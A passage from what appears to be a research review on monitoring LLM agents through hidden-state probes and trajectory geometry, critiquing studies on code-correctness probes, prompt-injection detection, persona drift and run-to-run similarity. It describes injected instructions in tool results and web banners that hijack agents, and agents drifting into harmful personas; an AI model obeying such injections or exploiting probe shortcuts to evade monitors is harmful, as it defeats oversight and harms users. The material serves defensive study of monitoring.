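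| Partial correctness | fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Regression | a test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Each label applies until the next edit, and everything before the first edit gets the original program's label. Silva and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every fifth token the agent wrote, after layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40. They trained a separate linear probe for each property and layer, and kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. They computed the AUROCs over token positions pooled across tasks, not over whole runs.

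The probes generally did best in the middle layers. For full correctness with Qwen3.6 on SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC was 0.66 at layer 1, 0.83 at layers 21 and 31, and 0.78 at layer 40. When Silva and colleagues shuffled the training labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, so the probes had learned a real link between the activations and correctness. But this control can't show what the probes detected, because a probe that detected anything that tends to accompany correct code would pass it too.

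One such thing is whether the agent has edited the code yet. A SWE-bench task starts from a program that fails some of its tests, so every position before the first edit is labeled "not correct". Suppose that half of all positions come before the first edit, and the program is correct at half of the others. Out of 100 positions, 25 are then correct and 75 are not. A score that is 0 before the first edit and 1 after it, regardless of whether any edit was good, ranks each correct position above the 50 early ones and ties it with the other 25 incorrect ones. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (50 + 12.5)/75, or 0.83.

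These proportions are invented, but the concern is realistic. With Qwen3.6 on SWE-bench Verified, 57% of runs had at most one edit, so their labels could change at most once, at that edit. Qwen3.6 also made fewer edits than Laguna on both benchmarks, which might explain part of its higher AUROC. Silva and colleagues do not report results restricted to positions after the first edit, or a baseline that uses only the step number. Task difficulty may also contribute, and a later reanalysis of the same trajectories examined that possibility.

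The results for well-formedness suggest another shortcut. On SWE-bench Verified, where more than 92% of the labels were positive, the probes performed close to chance. On SWE-bench Pro, where only 52 to 57% were positive, they did much better, but layer 1 was almost as good as the best layer (0.76 against 0.78 for Laguna). The model has hardly begun to process the code after one layer, so the probe may be recognising the programming language, if programs in some languages fail to compile more often than others. This would also explain why the well-formedness probes performed close to chance when Silva and colleagues applied them to the other benchmark.

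The probes for full correctness held up better in that test, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.78 at the best layer, so they do not depend on features specific to one benchmark. But a probe that only detected whether the agent had made an edit would also transfer, because both benchmarks start from failing programs.

### Looking ahead to later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each k up to 50 to predict the state of the program k steps later. When predicting full correctness with Laguna, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-bench Pro at k = 0. These fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at k = 25, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60. The researchers call how far ahead such predictions succeed the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps. In their view, the agent roughly represents the programs it will write well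 before it writes them.

However, the state of a program changes only when the agent edits it, and the agent edits rarely. If no edit falls between step 20 and step 30, a probe that reads the program's state at step 20 also "predicts" it at step 30. To see how far this alone could go, suppose that a share s of the labels carries over from one step to the other, and that the rest are drawn afresh with the same chance of being correct. A probe that reads only the current state would then have an AUROC of

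AUROC(k) = 0.5 + s · (AUROC(0) − 0.5)

On SWE-bench Pro, s = 0.47 would produce the observed fall from 0.82 to 0.65. On SWE-bench Verified, s = 0.19 would produce the fall from 0.77 to 0.55. Silva and colleagues do not report the true shares, but both values are plausible with so few edits per run, so the decline could occur without any foresight.

The choice of positions adds to the problem. Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of each run so that they could use the same positions for every k. No run could exceed 100 steps, so all the remaining positions come from the first 50, and a run of 60 steps contributes only its first ten. Many of these positions must precede the first edit. At k = 0, the probe can do well by detecting that an early edit has occurred. At k = 50, it is nearly forecasting the outcome of a long run from its opening steps, and weak information about the task's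 difficulty might be enough to reach 0.52 or even 0.60. A plateau fits this explanation better than it fits planning, since difficulty stays the same throughout a run, while a plan should be less definite about steps further ahead. A second analysis, with k only up to 15, left out far fewer steps and showed the same decline, but labels carry over there too.

A fairer test of planning would use only positions where the program fails and the agent will edit it within the next k steps. The probe would have to distinguish edits that repair the program from edits that don't, preferably across runs of the same task. Even if it succeeded, it might only be detecting plans already stated in the text, because agents often describe a change in their written reasoning before making it. Comparing the probe with a text classifier given the same prefix would show whether the hidden state adds any information.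 Silva and colleagues report neither test, so their result shows that hidden states weakly predict later program states, but not that the agent planned its edits.

### Whether the agent has received a new task

A more basic way to monitor for drift might be to check what task the model currently represents as its own. *Goal-Drift Probes* showed that a probe can often identify the agent's task from hidden states. Detecting a change in that task without a list of all possible tasks is harder.

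Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, proposed to compare the model with itself. They studied applications in which a model answers a request using outside text, such as a web page, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in that text. They recorded the hidden state at the last token twice, once with only the user's request in the context and once with the outside text added. The difference is the activation delta:

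Δ = h(request + text) − h(request)

Each time, they wrapped the input in a prompt that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, so the last token comes just before the model would name its tasks. They found that this wrapping may not be necessary. A linear probe then classified each delta as clean or as containing an injected task. The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request, so one probe can serve many requests.

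In six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, a probe on the best layer had an AUROC of at least 0.99, even on kinds of attack that were not in the training data. Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether the probe was only detecting questions in the text. They compared direct instructions ("please answer: what's the capital of France?") with passages that contained the same questions in ordinary prose, followed by the answer. With a small Phi-3 model, the AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23. The deeper hidden states evidently distinguish an instruction to answer a question from text that only mentions it.

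What they call "task drift" is closer to exposure to a new instruction. They used a small trained network to measure how far the hidden state had moved from the original request, and the distances were similar whether or not the model had carried out the injected task. A monitor based on deltas would therefore flag an agent that read a malicious instruction and ignored it. This may be acceptable for blocking attacks, but it would be a false alarm if the goal is to detect an agent that has drifted from its task. The experiments also covered only single requests, whereas in long runs ordinary tool results keep giving the agent legitimate new things to do.

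Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, moved the question to agents with many steps. They dropped the subtraction and read one hidden state just before the agent begins its reply. Their label is explicitly about exposure, and is positive when the latest tool result contains an attack. They tested eight open models, the largest of which, Kimi-K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so this is one of the few findings that extend beyond models of modest size. When the environment, the attack and the system prompt were all new to the probe, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98. (They picked each model's best layer on the same test data, so these figures are slightly optimistic.)

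In these experiments, agents obeyed attacks that a probe could easily detect in their hidden states, so the information readable there did not determine what the agents did. Dong and colleagues had a model rewrite attacks repeatedly and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. On these, the probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.999. Probes on the models' base versions, before any training as assistants, were almost as good.

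Dong and colleagues also ran trajectories from the other models through Qwen3-8B, and its probe performed about as well as each model's own. This is useful for monitoring closed models, but Qwen3-8B took no part in those runs and has no access to the acting agent's beliefs, so its probe detects something in the text that any competent reader could pick up. The acting model's own probe may be detecting only the same thing.

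A probe that seems to detect malicious content may be detecting something else. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots. The probe distinguished screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, the AUROC against clean screenshots was still 0.998. Comparing malicious banners directly with scrambled ones gave an AUROC of 0.489, about chance, so the probe had apparently learned to detect a banner with text on it. It ranked malicious banners somewhat above harmless instructions (AUROC 0.718), so the meaning of the words may have contributed a little. There were only 20 test trajectories and five harmless instructions.

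Dong and colleagues respond that this study used a small training set. In their own data, the gap between training and test performance shrank as they added examples, which they take as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. More data should remove shortcuts specific to a few attacks, but a cue that all attacks share, such as text that doesn't belong in a tool result, would still work in every test set. Only matched controls like the scrambled banner can expose it. The rephrased questions of Abdelnabi and colleagues are such a control, and their probe passed, so a probe can avoid this problem.

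The log of a run can sometimes provide information that these probes miss. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a small network on recorded tool calls and results, without any hidden states, to separate attacks that an agent obeyed from attacks that it resisted. The network identified hijacked runs with an F1 score of 0.983 and flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted. These results are not directly comparable with those of the probes, because the network also reads the actions that follow the attack. All the runs were synthetic and had at most 11 steps. The fictional company and contacts in a run were enough to classify 86.9% of runs correctly, so the score on real logs could be much lower.

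### What the agent needs from its history

During a long run, the context may fill up with old results. An agent can then compress its history into a summary or recall something it removed earlier. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* looks for signs of both needs in the hidden states of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, using 72,912 decision points from 2,521 trajectories. A language model labeled the points where compression or recall was needed, so the labels are judgements about the text rather than facts that a test could settle.

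The probes had an AUROC of 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. The table compares them with simpler predictors and with probes on hidden states the researchers computed after removing parts of the history. The last four rows use a slightly different setup. In at least the first of these rows, a small neural network replaces the linear probe.

| Input to the predictor | Share of full context | Compression | Recall |
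|---|---|---|---|
| Context length and number of turns | – | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| The same plus the type of the last tool | – | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word frequencies in the last two exchanges | – | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Text embedding of the last two exchanges | – | 0.546 | 0.594 |
| Hidden state, full context (linear probe) | 100% | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, full context | 100% | 0.829 | 0.780 |
| Hidden state, task and last two exchanges | 26% | 0.776 | 0.761 |
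| Hidden state, task and last exchange | 18% | 0.746 | 0.725 |
| Hidden state, task only | 9% | 0.604 | 0.717 |

For compression, context length alone gives 0.751, so the hidden state adds about 0.08. For recall, length is almost useless. The text baselines score low, but they used only the last two exchanges, whereas the main probe used hidden states from the whole context. It is fairer to compare them with the probe that used hidden states for the task and the last two exchanges, which still does much better (0.761 against 0.610 for recall). But that probe's input also includes the task description, which the last row suggests matters a great deal.

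With only the task description and system prompt, the AUROC for recall is still 0.717. These stay essentially the same throughout a run, so they can indicate which tasks require a lot of recall but not at which step the agent needs it. Most of the recall signal may therefore be a property of the task. Adding the whole history raises the AUROC by only about 0.06, which is no larger than the variation between the five random data splits (a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.07 for most recall probes). Without any history, the AUROC for compression falls to 0.604, so that probe does depend on what has happened in the run.

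The researchers built a memory controller that uses the compression probe but not the recall probe. On a benchmark of 260 tasks, the controller cut the tokens used per task from 2.69 million to 0.72 million, while the average score hardly changed (69.9 before, 69.4 after). This saving is not evidence that the probe picks good moments to compress, because compressing the history at any time would save tokens. The researchers tested the system without compression and without recall, but not with the same compression at fixed or random times. The controller also reads hidden states from the Qwen3.5 model even when a different model is doing the task. As with injected instructions, the signal then reflects how a separate model processes the transcript, not what the acting agent represents.

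### When the probe and the tests disagree

Suppose the agent working on the Django date bug edits the parser at step 21. A probe for full correctness then gives a probability of 0.9 that the program passes its tests, but the tests fail. A monitor would show this same result in any of three cases. The agent may wrongly believe its repair works, which would be a loss of agreement with the environment. The probe may have misread a hidden state that represents the failure correctly. Or the model may have formed no estimate at all, and the probe responded to something else, such as the confident tone in which agents describe a finished edit.

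A probe's overall accuracy, measured against test results, does not show whether its disagreements with the tests come mostly from the model's errors or the probe's. For example, suppose a model's internal estimate of whether the code works is right 80% of the time, and a probe reads this estimate correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The probe's output disagrees with the tests when the model is right and the probe misreads it (0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases), or when the model is wrong and the probe reads it correctly (0.2 × 0.9 = 18%). When both are wrong, the errors cancel out. The total is 26%, and about two thirds of the disagreements are the model's errors. If the two accuracies are swapped, the total is still 26%, but about two thirds of the disagreements are the probe's errors.

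Training on test results makes the ambiguity worse. Silva and colleagues trained their probes to match the test results rather than what the model took to be true. If a hidden state contains both a mistaken estimate and clues that reveal the mistake, the best probe will use the clues. It could then correctly predict a failure that the agent has overlooked, and the mismatch between probe and tests would disappear even though the agent was wrong. Any probe is also limited in what it can read, because the benchmark's tests are normally hidden from the agent. The agent might pass every test it can run and still fail the hidden ones.

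The most direct way to estimate the probe's error rate is to check it where the model is very unlikely to be mistaken, such as right after the agent has run the tests and the output lists the failures. If the probe still gives 0.9 then, the probe is probably at fault. This is only a partial check, since a probe that works well next to explicit test output may work badly without it.

A researcher could also infer the model's estimate from the probabilities it assigns to opposing statements. Dong and colleagues did this for prompt injection. They gave the model pairs of opposing statements about its situation, measured which one it assigned a higher probability at the start of its reasoning, and checked whether this preference rose and fell with the probe's score. For some models, the score tracked the statement that a risk of prompt injection was present. For others, it tracked more specific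 cues, such as malicious instructions in a tool result. In the Django case, the statements could be that the tests now pass and that they still fail. If the model also favoured the first, it would be more likely that the model was genuinely mistaken, although the result might depend on how the statements were worded.

Changing the context would separate the explanations further. The researcher could leave the broken code as it is and insert a false test report in which everything passes. If the model accepts the report, a probe that reads how the model represents the program should give a higher score, while a probe that responds to flaws in the code itself should change little. The agent's next action also helps, because an agent that represents its repair as correct should submit it instead of continuing to debug. But a probe that had only learned to recognise when an agent is about to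 finish would predict the same action. To rule that out, the researcher would have to change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the agent's edits change. Silva and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

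## Measuring how hidden states move, within a run and across repeated runs

Some measures apply a fixed formula directly to the recorded hidden states, so they need no trained probe. They compare a run's hidden states with one another, with a fixed direction, or with those from other runs of the same task. Interpreting a high or low value still requires finished runs with known outcomes.

### Temporal curvature and variance slope

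Liang and colleagues define two such measures for agents that exchange many messages with a user. They keep one hidden state per turn (h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on), taken at the end of the user's message. Temporal curvature, as in the first section, is the cosine of the angle between the latest displacement, vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and the one before it:

κₜ = (vₜ · vₜ₋₁) / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₋₁‖)

This measure is 1 if the hidden state keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and −1 if it reverses direction. The name "curvature" is confusing here, because a higher value means a straighter path. *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) uses "curvature" for the angle itself, so a higher value means a sharper bend. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the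 same definition.

Variance slope measures whether the hidden states spread out as the run goes on. For the states from turn 0 to turn λ, with mean h̄, the spread is

V(λ) = (1/λ) ∑ᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Liang and colleagues compute V(1), V(2) and so on up to the current turn and fit a straight line through them. The line's slope, βₜ, is positive if the run keeps reaching new regions and negative if later hidden states stay close to the average of the earlier ones.

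The cosine between successive displacements and the slope of the spread are both easy to work out for hidden states with only two numbers. In this example, run A passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Its displacements are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71. The spread is 0.5 after two states and 1.33 after three, a slope of +0.83. Run B passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.2). Its displacements, (1, 0) and (−1, 0.2), almost cancel, and the cosine is −0.98. The spread falls from 0.5 to 0.35, a slope of −0.15.

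Variance slope (β) depends on the size of the hidden-state vectors, so a β threshold cannot carry over from one model to another without rescaling. Doubling every hidden state quadruples β but leaves temporal curvature (κ) unchanged.

### The cosine for unrelated states

The cosine between consecutive changes in hidden state is close to −0.5 when the states are unrelated, so a negative value does not by itself show that the agent has reversed its reasoning.

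To see why, suppose that h₀, h₁ and h₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, and let S be the average squared distance of a draw from the mean. The mean cancels out in each displacement, so we can treat it as zero. The product of the two displacements is

(h₁ − h₀) · (h₂ − h₁) = h₁·h₂ − h₁·h₁ − h₀·h₂ + h₀·h₁

Three of these terms average zero because they are products of independent draws. The fourth, −h₁·h₁, averages −S. Each displacement is the difference of two independent draws, so its average squared length is 2S. The cosine is therefore about −S/2S = −0.5 if the variation is spread over many dimensions. Geometrically, three random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly the same distance apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle. A path along two of its sides turns by about 120 degrees at the corner, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5.

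Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, derive a more general result for their work on brain recordings. Suppose each state keeps a share φ of the previous state and adds fresh noise. The cosine between successive displacements is then

(φ − 1)/2

The cosine is −0.5 when φ = 0 and the states are unrelated, and it rises to 0 when φ = 1 and the state follows a random walk. A value of −0.2 corresponds to φ = 0.6, so successive states have a good deal in common. The negative values arise without any built-in mechanism for reversing direction.

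The cosine between consecutive steps can be negative even when the hidden state moves steadily in one direction. Suppose it moves by the same vector at every turn, with squared length D, while the wording of each message adds independent noise with variance S. The cosine is then about (D − S)/(D + 2S). If D is half of S, this is −0.2.

The value also depends on how often researchers sample the hidden state. Xu and colleagues found that sampling a speech model's activations less often made the path look more bent. In their formula, keeping only every tenth state replaces φ with φ¹⁰. If φ is 0.9, the cosine falls from −0.05 to −0.33, even though the process is the same. Values measured from token to token therefore can't be compared with those measured from turn to turn.

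How much the path bends also depends on the layer and the text. Hosseini and Fedorenko measured how sharply the path turns from token to token in GPT-2 models. The path became straighter from the first layers to the middle ones, but only in trained models. In the middle layers, sentences with more surprising words had paths that bent more. If the same holds from turn to turn, which they did not test, an unexpected error message would bend the path even if the agent handled it well.

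### Failed and successful runs

Liang and colleagues tested their measures on four tasks. In Math and Code, a user reveals a problem piece by piece over several messages. Airline and Retail come from τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which the agent must follow company policy and use tools to look up or change bookings and orders. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in six combinations of task and model, and both measures were higher in successful runs in all six. The table gives the difference in average temporal curvature and whether the difference in variance slope was statistically significant.

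| Task | Difference in temporal curvature | Difference in variance slope |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.047 | significant |
| Code | 0.148 | significant |
| Retail, Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | significant |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 0.035 | significant |
| Airline, Qwen3-14B | 0.049 | not significant (p = 0.30) |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 0.088 | not significant (p = 0.057) |

They conclude that failing runs reverse direction more often and converge too early on a narrow region. The consistent sign across six settings is encouraging, but the result could have a simpler explanation. In the formula from Xu and colleagues, a difference of 0.03 to 0.15 in the cosine corresponds to a difference of 0.06 to 0.30 in φ. A difference of that size could arise if successive messages had somewhat less in common in failed runs, perhaps because the user kept correcting misunderstandings. The same model also played the user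 in these experiments, so a confused simulated user could produce both the erratic hidden states and the failure.

Run length could also explain the differences in temporal curvature. Failed runs were systematically longer because of retries and stalled exchanges, and Liang and colleagues warn that this alone can distort both measures. They argue that numbering the turns from zero and taking exactly one hidden state from each removes the problem. This allows comparisons at the same turn, which they plot for Math, but the differences in the table come from averages over each whole run. A long failed run's average includes late turns that a short successful run doesn't have. If the cosine tends to fall late in any conversation, failed runs will have a lower average for that reason alone.

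The results also depend on what the agent is doing. Liang and colleagues sorted the agent's actions into reading from the database, writing to it, responding to the user, and transferring the user to a human, which ends the run. They looked at every sequence of three consecutive actions. On Airline, 23.6% of the sequences in failed runs were three responses in a row, compared with 9.1% in successful runs. Transfers appeared in 29.2% of sequences in successful runs and 7.5% in failed ones. Counting these actions requires only the transcript. An agent that only talks to the user probably also has less varied hidden states than one that searches, edits and responds, so a low variance slope may partly reflect a lack of variety in the agent's actions.

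However, the measures also separated successes from failures among sequences of the same type, which a count of actions cannot do. The separation was clearest for three responses in a row and slight for sequences made up mostly of reading. In a two-dimensional projection of the three-response sequences, the hidden states of successful runs started near those for writing and transferring, then moved to the edge of the region for responses, while those of failed runs stayed inside that region. One explanation is that the responses in successful runs more often came after the agent had changed a booking, whereas those in failed runs came after more talk, a difference that would also be visible in the transcript.

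### Choosing when the agent should think

Liang and colleagues also used the measures during a run. The Qwen3 models can either write out a long chain of reasoning before acting ("thinking") or act directly. From the third turn on, the agent thought only when temporal curvature fell below a threshold or, in another version, when variance slope rose above a threshold. Temporal curvature needs three hidden states, so it has no value for the first two turns. The agent always thought on those turns, except under the policy of never thinking. The table gives success rates on τ-Bench in percent, with five trials per task. The averages in the last column are calculated from their figures.

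| When the agent thinks | Retail, 14B | Airline, 14B | Retail, 32B | Airline, 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.6 | 19.6 | 34.7 | 13.6 | 24.1 |
| First two turns only | 36.1 | 34.8 | 40.5 | 28.0 | 34.9 |
| Always | 30.7 | 35.6 | 38.4 | 36.4 | 35.3 |
| When variance slope is high | 39.3 | 39.2 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 38.1 |
| When temporal curvature is low | 39.7 | 38.4 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
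| When a trained classifier predicts failure | 39.8 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 39.7 |

Success rose from 24.1% when the agent never thought to 39.6% when one of two geometric triggers prompted it to think, and the agent used 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% figure takes the better trigger in each setting, but temporal curvature alone does almost as well. More importantly, thinking on the first two turns, without using the hidden states, already raises success to 34.9% and saves about 5% of the tokens. Roughly 11 of the 15 percentage points therefore come from thinking on those two turns, and temporal curvature adds about 4.5.

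Even this smaller gain is uncertain. The success rates on Airline are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 runs per setting (50 tasks with five trials each). With Qwen3-14B, the gain over thinking on only the first two turns would then be nine runs. The best threshold ranged from −0.10 to −0.20 across the four settings. On Retail with Qwen3-14B, a threshold of −0.25 gave 36.3%, about the same as thinking on only the first two turns. If Liang and colleagues chose each threshold using the runs they report, the gain is somewhat inflated.

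It's also unclear whether the triggers work by detecting failure. The variance trigger fires when the slope is high, which was typical of successful runs, yet it still gained about 3 points over thinking on the first two turns. A trigger that fired when the agent was about to read from the database reached 39.3% on Retail with Qwen3-14B, close to the 39.7% for temporal curvature (on Airline, responding was a better cue than reading). Perhaps a few more turns of thinking help almost regardless of when they happen. Liang and colleagues didn't test this by having the agent think equally often at random turns. More thinking isn't always better, since on Retail thinking on every turn did worse than thinking on the first two with both models.

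### Distance travelled

A path has a length as well as a direction. Run A above travels a total distance of 2.41 and ends 2.24 from where it started. Run B travels 2.02 and ends 0.2 away. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) compares measures like these in models that reason towards a single answer. When the answer was correct, the hidden states generally ended further from where they started, and often travelled less in total.

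*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* found that hidden states varied more when the reasoning was correct. The difference was clearest for subjects that require reasoning and weaker for questions of knowledge. The two studies measure somewhat different things, so they need not contradict each other, but someone building a monitor can't assume that a lot of movement is either good or bad. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the size of each change to describe the path's geometry rather than to judge the quality of the reasoning, since good reasoning may branch or revise itself. We should expect the path of a coding agent's hidden states to double back when the agent finds a mistake and undoes its last edit.

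Additional formulas don't necessarily add information. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses Menger curvature, which is based on the circle through three successive points. But the paper first scales both displacements between those points to length 1, so the result depends only on the angle between them, as temporal curvature does. The paper also estimates how many dimensions a path occupies, which is closer to what variance slope measures.

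### Position along a fixed direction

None of these measures shows what the hidden state is moving towards. Researchers can learn more by choosing a direction with a known meaning and tracking the hidden state's position along it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model's persona, the character that its responses express. Developers train chat models to behave as a helpful assistant, and Lu and colleagues wanted to measure when a model departs from that character.

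They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They took 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each that told the model to play it. The model then answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model checked whether each response expressed the role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the tokens of those that did. They did the same for the model's normal responses. The axis is the difference between two averages:

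a = (mean for the normal assistant) − (mean over the fully played roles)

A response's position is the projection of its average hidden state h onto this axis a, (h · a)/‖a‖. A high value means the response is close to the normal assistant. Finding the axis requires labeled examples, but the computation is only averaging and subtraction, so there is no classifier to fit.

Lu and colleagues also found the main direction of variation among the roles without specifying it in advance. Its cosine similarity with the axis was more than 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, so the axis is not just a product of how they defined it. When they pushed hidden states away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to claim a human or other identity. Position on the axis therefore affects behaviour, and few of the agent studies have shown this for their signals.

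They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model acting as the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas for every pairing of models. The models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern appeared in all three models and with three simulated users.

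Much of this movement may be a direct response to the user rather than a slow drift. A text embedding of the latest user message (a vector that summarises its meaning) explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before.

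These two figures alone don't establish that. If each message set the position regardless of where it was before, and successive messages were unrelated, the latest message should explain about half as much of the change in position as of the position itself, or roughly 27 to 38%. The observed 10% suggests that messages in the same conversation resemble each other. The embedding may therefore mostly identify the kind of conversation, and the position could still build up over several turns. One of the paper's case studies gives better support. Qwen was playing an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its position returned to the normal range after the user asked a series of practical questions. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time, though it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

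A position far from the assistant end shows that the model has left its usual persona, but not whether the new one is harmful. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon prompt led to more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely harmful.

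Lu and colleagues also limited how far the hidden state could move. With v as the axis and τ as the lowest position allowed, they replaced the hidden state h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the hidden state's position on the axis is below τ, the formula moves it along the axis to τ, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying the formula to several layers at once reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous role, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

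These experiments used conversations rather than agent runs. The models had no tools, no multi-step task and no extended reasoning (Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode). A conversation about code also differs from a run in which an agent edits a program fifty times. Because coding conversations kept the models near the assistant end of the axis, an agent that ruins its own patch might show no movement along it. The method could still be useful for agents if the axis were built from data relevant to their work, such as a comparison of runs that kept to the task with runs that abandoned it.

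### Similarity between repeated runs

Mehta and Datta use the term *representational commitment* for the degree to which repeated runs have settled into similar hidden states. They measure it by the average cosine similarity at a fixed step:

Sim = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

Ten runs give 45 pairs. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-70B, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. Half were easy yes-or-no questions, and half were hard questions that needed at least two retrieval steps. The agent could search, retrieve documents and finish, in up to 25 steps.

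Like temporal curvature, this measure has no natural zero. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part that all runs share, with squared length 9, and a part specific to the run, with squared length 1. Two runs whose specific parts are unrelated still have a similarity of 0.90. The averages of 0.90 to 0.93 that Mehta and Datta report for different groups of questions are therefore not in themselves evidence of close agreement, and only differences between questions or conditions are informative.

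They compared similarity with how much the ten runs of a question varied in length. They measured this variation as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean, so runs of 5 and 25 steps vary far more than runs of 12 and 13. The correlation was absent at the first two steps and strongest at step 4, where it was −0.35. This result held after correcting for the 55 combinations of step and layer they had searched. The correlation also appeared with two other models on the same questions (−0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium at step 4).

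The correlation was much stronger with Llama on StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated reasoning steps. It reached −0.83 at step 3, but the runs were only about five steps long. The hidden state comes from the end of the agent's action, so at step 3 it may already reflect that some runs are finishing while others continue searching. That would make both the hidden states and the run lengths differ.

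The HotpotQA correlation comes entirely from the easy questions. It was −0.57 for those and −0.02 for the hard ones, where a warning would be more useful. Much of the overall correlation also reflects shared retrieval, because runs that read the same documents have similar hidden states and tend to behave similarly. Controlling only for which documents the runs retrieved left a correlation of −0.31, but no significant correlation remained after controlling for the words in the retrieved passages. As described in the first section, those words predict variation in length better than hidden states do.

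The AUROCs in this study measure how well a monitor ranks questions whose runs vary a lot in length above questions whose runs vary little, not how well it predicts failure. The best figure, 0.97 for Llama, comes from comparing only the most and least variable fifths of the questions, which leaves out the middle 60% that are hardest to classify. When Mehta and Datta divided all questions at the median, the best AUROC was 0.85 for Llama and 0.88 for Qwen.

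Even these figures use the best of five feature sets for each model. Plain similarity reached 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen but only 0.55 to 0.58 for Llama, close to guessing. Llama's 0.85 came from features based on the main directions of variation in the hidden states, which gave only 0.67 for Qwen. No single formula yet works well for both models. The monitor also needs several runs of each question. The average AUROC was 0.81 with three partial runs and 0.97 with all ten, which suggests that both figures come from the easier comparison.

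A comparison with simpler predictors is inconclusive. The number of documents in the context had an AUROC of only 0.06 when the questions were divided at the median. Reversed, this would be 0.94, better than any of the hidden-state features. Mehta and Datta do not count the reversed score, because they would have had to choose the direction after seeing the labels. Document count also had almost no correlation with variation in length (0.04), so a nearly perfect ranking in either direction is implausible. The extreme AUROC may be an artifact of the test, which trains a classifier on all questions but one and then scores the one left out. A classifier with a useless input bases its score on the share of variable questions in its training data, and that share is slightly lower whenever the question left out is itself variable. This can push the AUROC far below 0.5.

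The most important finding is that agreement between runs shows consistency but not correctness, because, as noted in the first section, similarity levels for questions the agent mostly got right overlapped with those for questions it kept getting wrong. An agent that misreads a question the same way every time will search for the same documents and reach the same wrong conclusion, with similar hidden states throughout. An operator who treated high similarity as a sign of reliability would approve these wrong answers.

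Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle on an approach by adding an instruction after step 3 to commit to one strategy and not start over. For comparison, they ran one version with neutral text of the same length and another with no added text. All three versions of a question had the same history through step 3, so differences in earlier retrieval cannot explain the results.

| Text added after step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
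|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Neutral text | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the neutral text. Compared with the unmodified agent, the reduction was 15% and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the 28% therefore comes from the neutral text, which seems to have made the runs slightly more erratic. The neutral text also raised similarity considerably, probably because every run now contained the same extra sentences, but it did not make the agent more consistent. Someone monitoring similarity alone would have wrongly concluded that it had.

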